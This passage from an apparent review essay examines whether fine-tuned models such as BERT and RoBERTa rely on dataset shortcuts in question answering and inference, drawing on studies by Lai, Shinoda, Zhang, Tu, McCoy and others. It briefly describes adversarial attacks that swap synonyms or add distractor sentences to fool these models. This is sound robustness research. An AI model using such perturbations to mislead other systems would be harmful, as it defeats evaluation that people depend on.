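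Branco and colleagues ran similar transfer tests with RoBERTa, and one result limits how much PIQA's cues can explain. After training on PIQA, RoBERTa scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20% and a model shown only the options scores about 22%. So what RoBERTa learned from PIQA, or kept from pre-training, worked on questions whose options offer almost no cue. But the same model scored 23.0% on ARC, slightly below chance, so the transfer is far from general.

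They also attacked the models by replacing words with near-synonyms until the answer changed. In one science question, changing "ability" to "capacity" in a wrong option made RoBERTa choose it. The attack reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by 27% on CommonsenseQA, 43% on the balanced ARCT, 62% on PIQA and 64% on ARC. Branco and colleagues think this supports their view that shortcuts affect the last three datasets. ARC doesn't fit that view well, because RoBERTa's accuracy fell most there even though it could get nothing from ARC's options alone. A model can evidently be fragile on a dataset without relying on cues in the options.

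There is some direct evidence that BERT uses more than shortcuts on CommonsenseQA. In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used two measures to examine what BERT's predictions depend on in commonsense tasks such as this one, and found that it uses relevant knowledge.

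## Why does fine-tuning learn the shortcut?

BERT has some of the knowledge that these tasks call for, so it isn't obvious why fine-tuning should lead it to match words or follow cues. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce the training loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answers. For N training examples, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

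where p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the right answer yᵢ for the input xᵢ. If a shortcut and the intended rule agree on every training question, both can bring the loss equally low, and the data can't decide between them. The outcome then depends on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data just as well. The model will generalise well if its bias favours the intended feature over the shortcut, as *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes.

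Most real datasets include some anti-shortcut examples, on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and these raise the loss of a model that follows it. Suppose one model reads the passage and gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on every question. A second model follows the shortcut and gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 where the shortcut works but 0.20 where it fails. If anti-shortcut examples make up a share ε of the training questions, the second model's loss is higher by ε × (log 0.95 − log 0.20), or about 1.56ε. This difference is 0.156 when 10% of the examples are anti-shortcut, about three times the first model's entire loss, but only 0.016 when 1% are.

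So reading gives a lower loss than the shortcut, but the advantage shrinks when there are fewer counterexamples, and a large model could get part of it by memorising the counterexamples. Whether the model learns to read or learns the shortcut then depends largely on how much harder reading is to learn.

### The same questions with and without a shortcut

To study why models learn shortcuts, researchers need questions that differ only in whether a shortcut works. No existing dataset had such labels, so Lai, Zhang and colleagues built two from SQuAD for *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021). Each question has a shortcut version and a challenging version, and a model can answer the challenging one only by recognising a paraphrase.

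One dataset tests the answer-type shortcut, with questions that start with "who", "when" or "where". Lai and colleagues reworded each question by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They kept a question only if no more than a quarter of its words, ignoring very common ones, still appeared in the sentence with the answer. One question is when Luther graduated. In the full passage, he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a model has to connect graduating with receiving a degree. For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentences with competing dates, which leaves 1506 as the only candidate.

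For the word-matching shortcut, they took questions that shared at least 75% of their words with the answer sentence in the passage, and replaced that sentence with a paraphrase. The shortcut version includes both the paraphrase and the original sentence, so matching words is enough to find the answer.

The two datasets contain 7,072 and 8,514 pairs. Lai and colleagues checked 20 pairs from each by hand and found that 76 of the 80 versions had a correct answer that a reader could find. Of the 36 usable challenging versions, 30 required the paraphrase. The shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut versions.

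They then trained BERT-base and the older model BiDAF on sets in which 0 to 90% of the questions had the shortcut. On the answer-type dataset, BiDAF's F1 on challenging test questions fell from 69 when no training questions had the shortcut to 55 when 90% did. Its score on shortcut questions hardly changed. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same trend on both datasets.

The 14-point drop probably has two causes. Lai and colleagues conclude that shortcut questions hinder a model from learning the harder skill. But raising the share of shortcut questions to 90% also cuts the number of challenging training questions from 6,306 to about 630, which would make the skill harder to learn even if the shortcut questions did no harm. Separating the two effects would require training another model on the 630 challenging questions alone.

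Even after training on challenging questions only, both models did much better on the shortcut versions of the answer-type dataset. Lai and colleagues suspected the models were guessing. A model that picks any date for a "when" question will sometimes be right when the passage has two dates, and always when it has one. To test this, they replaced the names, dates and places in the challenging passages with random ones of any type, so that the answer to a "who" question could be "America". Models trained only on these questions scored about the same on both versions, which supports their explanation. The gap still widened as the share of shortcut questions grew, so guessing doesn't account for the main trend.

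### What a model learns first

BERT also learns the shortcut questions faster. Lai and colleagues trained it on 1,000 questions from the answer-type dataset, either all shortcut or all challenging, and measured its F1 on those questions. BERT reached 90% F1 after 250 training steps on the shortcut versions and 350 on the challenging ones.

A related test blocked part of BERT's last layer, so fewer units could pass information to the output. BERT reached an F1 of 91% on shortcut questions with 96 units, but needed 384 for challenging ones. The test is meant to approximate a smaller model, but the approximation is loose because all the earlier layers still work at full size. The shortcut passages are also easier for any method, including careful reading, since they contain fewer wrong candidate answers or a second sentence with the answer.

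The learning curves for mixed training sets give more direct evidence. For every model, dataset and mixture, the score on shortcut questions rose steeply in the first few epochs, well ahead of the score on challenging ones. When 90% of the training questions were shortcut questions, BiDAF's score on challenging answer-type questions then stayed roughly level for 800 steps, while its score on shortcut questions held at about 85%. When only 10% were shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24 as the score on challenging questions passed 60%. Across both models and both datasets, the gap narrowed slightly in three of the four cases with 10% shortcut questions, but in only one of the four with 90%.

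Lai and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which at each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the total loss fastest. Learning an easy rule that answers 90% of the questions greatly reduces the loss early on, and the few remaining questions then have little influence on the total. The curves fit this explanation, though a narrowing of three points is modest evidence that models go on to learn the harder skill.

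Part of the early rise comes from learning some of the intended solution. Even a careful reader has to know that the answer to a "when" question is a time, and this knowledge narrows the choice on every question in the answer-type dataset, including the challenging ones. It becomes a shortcut if training stops before the model learns the rest of the solution.

### Shortcuts in competition

When several shortcuts would all work, models don't learn them equally. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base only on questions that can be answered correctly using any of the shortcuts they were comparing. They then tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts works, so a high score shows that the model has learned that shortcut.

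For SQuAD 1.1 and Natural Questions, they compared three rules:

- Position: look for the answer in the first sentence.
- Word matching: look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: pick the only name, date or other entity of the type the question asks for.

On both datasets and throughout training, both models scored highest on questions where the position shortcut worked. Their scores on those questions rose sharply in the first several hundred steps. The models learned more than position, though, since they did better where word or type matching worked than where no shortcut did. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions that no shortcut answers.

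For multiple choice, Shinoda and colleagues used RACE and ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions with four options. One rule picks the option that contains a particular cue word, and the other picks the option with the largest share of its words in the passage and question. To find the cue word, they checked how often options containing each word were correct, and chose the word whose rate differed most from the 25% expected by chance, given how often the word occurs. In RACE it was "and". Other high-ranking words were "above", "b" and "c", which presumably come from options like "all of the above" or "both B and C".

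The model relied more on word overlap early in training, but more on the cue word "and" by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may already be able to detect repeated words, while the link between "and" and the right option is specific to the dataset and takes hundreds of steps to learn.

### Measuring how learnable a shortcut is

To put a number on this, Shinoda and colleagues estimated a minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the right answers to someone who already has the questions. They train a model on a small portion of the data, use it to predict the next portion, retrain it on everything so far, and continue until the data run out. The total is

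L = Σᵢ Σₙ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, θᵢ)

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i portions, and the inner sum runs over the examples in the next one. A model that picks up the pattern early gives the right answers high probabilities early, and the total stays small. They calculated it on sets of questions where only one of the shortcuts works. The results, in thousands of bits, are comparable only within a dataset, because the datasets differ in size.

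| Dataset | Shortcut that works | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Cue word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Word overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
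| ReClor | Cue word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Word overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The multiple-choice figures are easier to interpret per question. Guessing among four options takes 2 bits per question, or 6,000 bits for the 3,000 RACE questions. BERT takes about 0.17 bits per question with the cue word available and about 1.4 with word overlap. On ReClor's 300 questions, guessing takes 600 bits, so BERT learned almost nothing from word overlap there.

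The models mostly relied more on the rules with shorter description lengths, but RoBERTa on SQuAD is an exception. It needs fewer bits for word matching than for position, yet it relied more on position when both worked. So how easily a model learns a rule in isolation doesn't fully determine which rule it relies on when more than one works.

Shinoda and colleagues also plotted how the loss changes as the weights move away from each shortcut solution in two random directions. They compared the plots only by eye, but the preferred shortcuts tended to lie in deeper and flatter regions of low loss. In a flat region, many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well, so training should have a better chance of ending up there.

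### How many counterexamples close the gap?

Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of anti-shortcut examples in a training set of fixed size. BERT-base scored equally well on shortcut and anti-shortcut questions once that share reached 70% for the position shortcut on SQuAD, 80% for the cue-word shortcut on RACE and 90% for the word-overlap shortcut on RACE. For word matching and type matching on SQuAD, the model scored higher on shortcut questions at nearly every share.

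However, equal scores may be the wrong target. A passage with a single date makes a "when" question easier for people too, so some gap should remain even for a model that doesn't use the shortcut. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this in measuring how much models rely on shortcuts in SQuAD. It compares a model's scores on questions where a shortcut applies and where it doesn't, and uses the same difference in human annotators' scores as a measure of natural difficulty. By that standard, the lasting gap for type matching could partly reflect easier questions. The points where the scores meet are also ambiguous, because a model trained mostly on answers outside the first sentence may learn to avoid the first sentence, and this new bias could offset the advantage it would otherwise get from easier questions.

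Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the more learnable a shortcut is, the fewer anti-shortcut examples a model needs. But in their summary of earlier work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) on simple grammatical tasks, models needed more anti-shortcut examples when the shortcut's cue was easier to extract from the pre-trained model. The results may differ because Lovering and colleagues looked for a low error on anti-shortcut examples, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut examples, which a model can also reach by doing worse on the shortcut ones. The question-answering result is the less secure of the two because it rests on only three points where the scores became equal, spread over two datasets.

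### Logic problems that BERT could solve

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that BERT can represent the intended rule for one kind of task, so an inability to represent it can't explain why BERT learns a shortcut there. Each problem in the task, called SimpleLogic, lists some facts and rules about a person in fixed English phrases, and the model must decide whether a further statement follows. For example, if Alice is kind and calm, anyone kind and calm is happy, and anyone happy is patient, then it follows in two steps that Alice is patient. The adjectives carry no meaning. Each problem uses at most 30 of them, and proofs take up to six steps.

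Forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies all the rules whose conditions are already proved, adds their conclusions to the proved facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues proved, by constructing suitable weights, that a BERT with n layers can carry out n − 2 of these steps. One layer arranges the input, and each later layer performs one step. The version they built at the size of BERT-base solved every problem of up to ten steps.

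They then tried to train BERT-base to do the same. They generated 560,000 problems with a method called Rule-Priority, which picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. They generated another 560,000 with Label-Priority, which first decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and the correct procedure is the same for both. The table shows accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

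| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
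| Both | Label-Priority with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

When BERT is trained on problems from one of two generators, it is nearly perfect on new problems from that generator, but its accuracy falls towards chance (50%) on problems from the other. Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve this, since accuracy fell again when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed one generator.

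They conclude that BERT has not learned to reason. That is hard to dispute for the version trained on Label-Priority, which fails at two steps. But the version trained on Rule-Priority still gets 96% of the three-step problems right on unfamiliar data, so it may have learned something close to the procedure for short proofs and relied on other patterns for long ones.

### Cues without careless annotators

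SimpleLogic contains cues even though it has no writers whose habits could create them. The cues arise because, in logic, adding a rule can never undo a proof, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely a given statement is to follow. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer is "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Having more facts also makes "true" more likely. Rules with more conditions are harder to trigger, so a higher average rule length is a cue for "false".

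These correlations exist under both generators but differ in strength, so a model that has learned one generator's pattern will misjudge the other's problems. To check that BERT uses the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data, in which half of the problems are true at each number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original BERT's accuracy fell from 95.5% on the original data to 88.3% on the balanced data. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. But a BERT trained on the balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on it than on the original data, so the balanced problems seem to be somewhat harder. That leaves roughly 4.6 of the 7.2 points to be explained by reliance on the number of rules. Balanced training also raised accuracy on six-step Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, still far below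 the 99.0% that BERT reaches when trained on such problems.

Removing all the cues at once is impractical. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature are true, where p is above one half. To make half of them false without ending up with fewer problems, one has to generate at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many as before, because only a share 1 − p of them will be false. Among problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908, so the factor is about 5.5. If the average rule length also lies in a certain narrow range, p rises to 0.975 and the factor to 20. If the problems also have exactly 58 rules, p is 0.991 and the factor is 55.6. Combinations of cues predict the answer better than single cues, so balancing them requires generating more problems, and nobody can list all the combinations.

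SimpleLogic is very different from ordinary reading, and its cues don't occur in SQuAD. But it shows that enough capacity and hundreds of thousands of correct examples don't guarantee that a model will learn the intended procedure.

### What pre-training contributes

Pre-training affects which rule fine-tuning finds because it sets the starting point. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base have the same architecture, so the differences between them in Shinoda and colleagues' tests must come mainly from their pre-trained weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues' main result is that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model is predicted by how easily a researcher can extract the feature from the pre-trained model and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide.

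The clearest evidence on rare counterexamples comes from two tasks close to question answering. In MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same. In both datasets, the answer is usually yes when the pair shares most of its words, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. The test sets HANS and PAWS contain pairs where this shortcut fails. For instance, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply that the manager saw the tourists. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues compared models with and without pre-training. Half of the HANS pairs follow the shortcut, so a model that always uses it scores 50%.

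| | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training helps a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. Among MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 resemble the anti-shortcut pairs in HANS, with every word of the second sentence also in the first. To test whether the models learned from such pairs, the researchers removed non-entailed pairs from the training set, starting with those with the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most pre-trained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference.

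So the models had learned to resist the shortcut from counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, which BERT without pre-training failed to do. Pre-training had not made them generally immune to it. This experiment shows less clearly how few counterexamples they need, because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, many more than the closest 727. Better evidence comes from BERT-base trained on QQP together with other datasets. When Tu and colleagues removed just 228 anti-shortcut pairs from QQP's 364,000, accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs.

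The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on how hard they are to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, whose sentences come from a few templates, accuracy quickly reached 100%. With the same number of PAWS pairs, which are longer and more varied, the models had difficulty reaching 90%. This difficulty probably explains why QQP's 247 PAWS-like pairs weren't enough.

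Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on the MNLI development set levelled off after about three epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Earlier work that trained the same model for less time reported 53.8% on HANS, compared with 62.5% in this study. Researchers often fine-tune for two or three epochs because the held-out score stops improving, so they may stop while the model is still learning from the counterexamples. The same schedule may not hold for SQuAD, but Lai and colleagues' curves also show accuracy on challenging questions lagging behind.

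A model that learns a shortcut during fine-tuning may keep its pre-trained abilities. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models pre-trained on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned on data with a spurious correlation. When the learning rate was small, removing only 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task and reduced it on the new one. Fine-tuning had apparently added a small shortcut mechanism to a model that still had its original ability. If BERT behaves the same way, a failure on perturbed text doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the information needed to answer.

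Shortcuts can also come from pre-training. *LEVI* (2024) argues this using a simple linear model. Suppose pre-training has given weight to a misleading feature that never varies in the fine-tuning data. The gradient for that weight is then zero, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, however clean the new data are.

### Equal test scores, different rules

Even with the same data and pre-trained weights, fine-tuned models can still differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the same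 models scored between 0% and 66%, with a mean of 19%.

McCoy and colleagues think that the loss has many minima that training could equally well reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later support for this from Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the runs that do well on word-overlap pairs in HANS and the runs that fail lie in separate basins of low loss. These runs can't be told apart by their held-out scores, so choosing the run with the best score wouldn't reliably select a model that handles word order.

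Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, add a caution about how to read such a wide range. Let cᵢ be 1 if a run gets test example i right and 0 otherwise. Over many runs, the variance of the accuracy on N examples is

Var = (1/N²) [Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

They found that the covariances dominate on HANS, because its examples come from templates and a run tends to get similar ones right or wrong together. HANS has about 1,000 subject-object swaps. If each run had a 19% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but McCoy and colleagues observed 17. The differences between runs are real, but the 1,000 pairs test much the same piece of knowledge, so they can't show how widely the runs differ in their grasp of language.

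Question-answering results vary much less between runs. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD ten times. Its mean F1 was 87.2 on ordinary questions, 63.7 under AddSent and 72.3 under AddOneSent, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 points. The scores under attack are higher than most other teams report for BERT-base, probably because their test files, with 3,560 and 1,787 questions, count the original and altered versions of Jia and Liang's 1,000 questions separately. The same data and starting weights led to nearly the same loss of points every time, so BERT's weakness for distractor sentences isn't due to a few unlucky runs.

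## Do these tests show that the model relies on shortcuts?

Researchers who perturb or ablate test questions usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The model scores about as high as people on held-out questions.
2. Its score drops sharply after a change that wouldn't alter a person's answer, or stays high after a change that removes information a person would need.
3. The model therefore relies on shortcuts.
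4. Its high score is therefore no evidence that it has the ability the dataset was meant to test.

These results don't prove that the model relies on shortcuts or that it can't read. Reliance on shortcuts may be the best explanation, but only if the changes to the test were fair and other explanations fit worse. Concluding that the model can't read takes more than this, because a model that uses a shortcut may also be able to read.

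### Unfair changes

A drop in score counts against a model only if a competent reader would still give the stored answer. Some automatic paraphrases don't meet this condition, such as the one that swapped who left Shirley in Oswego. Distractor sentences also lower people's scores by a few points, so only a model's additional loss is evidence of a shortcut.

Choosing test examples because a model fails on them distorts the score in another way. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that anyone can collect an imperfect model's errors into a test set on which it scores zero, and that score won't show how often the model is wrong. A careful annotator would also score 0% on a test made up only of questions where they disagreed with the majority answer. AddSent's worst-of-five rule is a milder form of this selection. AddOneSent doesn't use that rule, so its scores reflect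 a model's ordinary error rate more closely.

Bowman also objects to assuming that one model's failure applies to another. Jia and Liang's sixteen models were not pre-trained the way BERT was, yet papers from 2020 cited their result as a fact about current systems. To show how much had changed, Bowman compares an F1 of 50 under AddOneSent for ReasoNet, one of the sixteen, with 77 for the pre-trained model XLNet-base. That comparison probably overstates the improvement, because XLNet-base's score comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose test files seem to contain more unaltered questions. But RoBERTa-large's score of 80.6 in another experiment supports the same point. Evidence of a shortcut therefore applies only to the model tested and the dataset it was fine-tuned on.

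### Unfamiliar text

BERT may score low on shuffled passages because such text is unfamiliar to it, whatever rule it normally follows. Tests that delete text have the same problem. A model that gives the same answer without the passage may not normally use the passage, or it may behave oddly when half its input is missing.

The pattern of errors can help show whether a model relies on shortcuts or fails only because the text is strange. Strange text by itself should produce scattered mistakes, but the errors under AddSent and in the gibberish test on MCScript were the ones word matching would produce. Shuffling a whole passage gives no such pattern, and BERT recovers much of its loss on SQuAD after training on shuffled passages, so a low score on shuffled passages is weak evidence about how BERT treats normal text.

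Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a direct test of whether a model fails on perturbed questions because they are unfamiliar. They train the model further on a small number of perturbed examples, then test it again on both ordinary and perturbed questions. If it now does well on both, they attribute the earlier failure to a lack of variety in the original training data. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model. If the score on ordinary questions falls, that suggests the two datasets conflict in some way.

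All three outcomes occurred with models older than BERT. One test adds "and true is true" to the second sentence of each MNLI pair, and training on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap for a model called ESIM. Training on misspelled sentences hardly helped. On SQuAD with distractors, training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap but lowered its score on ordinary questions. The distractor always comes last, so BiDAF had probably learned to avoid answers from the last sentence.

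A model that recovers quickly may still have used a shortcut before the extra training. If BiDAF matched words because nothing in SQuAD penalised it, a few hundred counterexamples might be enough to correct this. Inoculation mainly helps distinguish a model that can't learn a better rule from one whose original training data didn't require one. Even when the score improves, the model may have learned a new shortcut. ESIM closed the gap on a test of numerical reasoning after 100 examples, but three simple rules correctly answer over 80% of that test.

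### What a partial-input score says about the full model

A partial-input baseline, such as RoBERTa trained on RACE without the passages, is a separate model. Its score shows that the questions and options contain clues to the answer, but not whether a RoBERTa trained with the passages uses those clues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from exercises that contain giveaways. A pupil who isn't given the text has to use the giveaways, but a pupil who has the text may still learn to do the exercises properly.

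Srikanth and Rudinger tested the idea on SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads a photo caption, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined. RoBERTa-base scored 70% when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on both sentences. They then chose test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the right answer changed. For example, one hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking an ox through a green field, and in the new one she rides it through the Sahara. A model that uses only the hypothesis will repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

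RoBERTa trained on both sentences got 73% of the 300 edited examples right. On a related task, judging whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely, it got about 76% of another 300 right. The word-counting model, retested on the edited text, scored 16% and 24.3% on the two sets. So RoBERTa usually answered according to the premise, even where the hypothesis alone had been enough to get the original answer.

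RoBERTa's 73% is still well below the 91% it scores on ordinary SNLI questions. Some of the difference comes from the edited examples, whose correct labels were not always clear. A second annotator, who labelled them without seeing the intended answers, agreed with the first on about 85%, assuming the three labels were equally common (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.78). RoBERTa was also right only 42% of the time when an edit turned an undetermined hypothesis into a true one, which contradicts the paper's claim that its accuracy was consistently above 70%. Even with only 50 examples, 42% is too low to be chance variation around 73%. Something in those hypotheses may have still suggested "undetermined" whatever the premise said.

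Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test and applied it to question answering as well. They replace one part of an example with the same part of another example, chosen at random, so both parts are still ordinary text. A SQuAD 2.0 question might then come with a passage about something else, and the model should abstain. The attentiveness score is the percentage of predictions that change after the swap, averaged over five random replacements. It includes only examples where the model originally gave an answer in SQuAD or labeled a hypothesis true or false in MNLI.

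| | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 98.0 | 74.6 |
| BERT-large | 98.0 | 64.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.3 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.2 | 69.8 |

On MNLI, between 25% and 36% of the models' judgements stay the same when an unrelated sentence replaces the premise. For those examples, this is fairly direct evidence that the full model bases its judgement on the hypothesis. The larger version of each model is less sensitive to the change of premise, although it is more accurate on the normal test.

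The SQuAD result mainly rules out a model that ignores the passage. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on word overlap could score almost perfectly on their test. Two random texts have few words in common, so such a model would abstain when given the new passage, just as a careful reader would. The result is also meaningful only if it counts abstentions. A changed answer would prove very little, because an answer copied from one passage seldom occurs in another.

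Swapping can also change the right answer in unexpected ways. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset, the expected answer was right for all the MNLI pairs and 98% of the SQuAD 2.0 pairs, but for only 70% of the SNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, the caption described a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard, and the hypothesis described a person in a hat crossing rough terrain with a big bag. The expected answer was "undetermined", but SNLI's annotators assume that both sentences describe the same scene, which makes the hypothesis false. Elazar and colleagues therefore left SNLI out of their analysis.

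### When the partial-input baseline fails

As SQuAD's coded-text result showed, a dataset with a low partial-input score may still contain cues that depend on two parts of the input together. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme example from SNLI. They added one of three code words to each premise and one of three others to each hypothesis. The combination gives away the answer:

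| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | True | Undetermined | False |
| Premise has C | False | True | Undetermined |
| Premise has E | Undetermined | False | True |

Every code word occurs once with each answer, so a single code word doesn't help predict the answer. A model that receives both code words can score 100% without using any other words. No partial-input baseline would detect this shortcut.

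Real data contain weaker versions of the same thing. BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. That 4.5-point gain is 15% of the 29.9 points the hypothesis-only model missed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the extra noun is "camera". With the noun, BERT correctly labels the hypothesis false, and the most similar training examples include children smiling at cameras.

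Feng and colleagues treat the extra word as a cue because they consider it useless to a person. That conclusion seems premature, since someone who knew that the premises were photo captions might also guess that a boy near a camera is smiling. Testing people with the same single noun would help settle the question.

They argue more convincingly that nobody can test for every cue. They suggest that if we could list every shortcut in a dataset, we would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

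### Finding the right sentence

Some behaviour that looks like a shortcut is part of normal reading. A person who wants the date of a battle will often skim for the battle's name and then look for a date nearby. Over 90% of SQuAD 1.1 questions need only one sentence, according to earlier work that Sugawara and colleagues cite, so answering them is mostly a matter of finding that sentence. Sugawara and colleagues accept that a question can test something difficult, such as combining facts, without requiring a precise understanding of the sentence that contains the answer. But if a question isn't meant to test something like that, they think it matters whether it can be answered from an unordered set of words.

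Word matching is a shortcut if the model doesn't check whether the sentence it finds answers the question. In the Super Bowl example, both the sentence about John Elway and the distractor about Jeff Dean share many words with the question. A reader who skims will stop at both, then reject the distractor because it is about a different game. BiDAF took its answer from the distractor. Distractors test for this check, so they are better evidence of a missing ability than most ablations are.

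A little of the failure may be excusable because every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so choosing the best match is sensible when nothing fits properly. But when a distractor is added, the sentence that does fit is still in the paragraph.

### Splitting the original questions

Mikula and colleagues avoid the problem of strange text by leaving the questions unmodified. They sort SQuAD's validation questions by whether a particular shortcut should work on them and compare a model's exact-match scores on the two groups.

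One suspected shortcut is to choose an answer close to a word from the question. To measure how much a model depends on it, they go through these steps:

1. For each question, a program counts the words in the passage between the answer and the nearest word from the question.
2. A threshold divides the questions into two groups. For this shortcut it is seven words, and 1,651 of the 10,570 questions fall in the group where models do worse, with the answer further away.
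3. The program draws 800 random questions from each group and computes the model's exact match. It repeats this 100 times.
4. For each group, it takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the 100 scores, with a lower end L and an upper end U.

The reported gap is the distance between the two ranges:

gap = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁)

The gap counts as zero if the ranges overlap. BERT-base scores 70.7% on the harder group and has a gap of 8.6 points. Mikula and colleagues estimate how much harder that group is for everyone by comparing the answers of SQuAD's human annotators with one another. People score 81.1% on the same group and have a gap of 0.3 points.

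These gaps are much smaller than the actual differences in score because they leave out the margins of error. With 800 questions, random variation alone can move a score near 70% by about 3.2 points in either direction, and a score near 85% by about 2.5. With these margins added back, the difference is roughly 14 points for BERT and about 5 for people. BERT's difference is still eight or nine points larger, so the comparison still holds, but people's 0.3-point gap doesn't mean that they find the two groups equally easy.

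Mikula and colleagues did the same for six other suspected cues. Each cell gives the exact match on the harder group, followed by the gap.

| Cue used to split the questions | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
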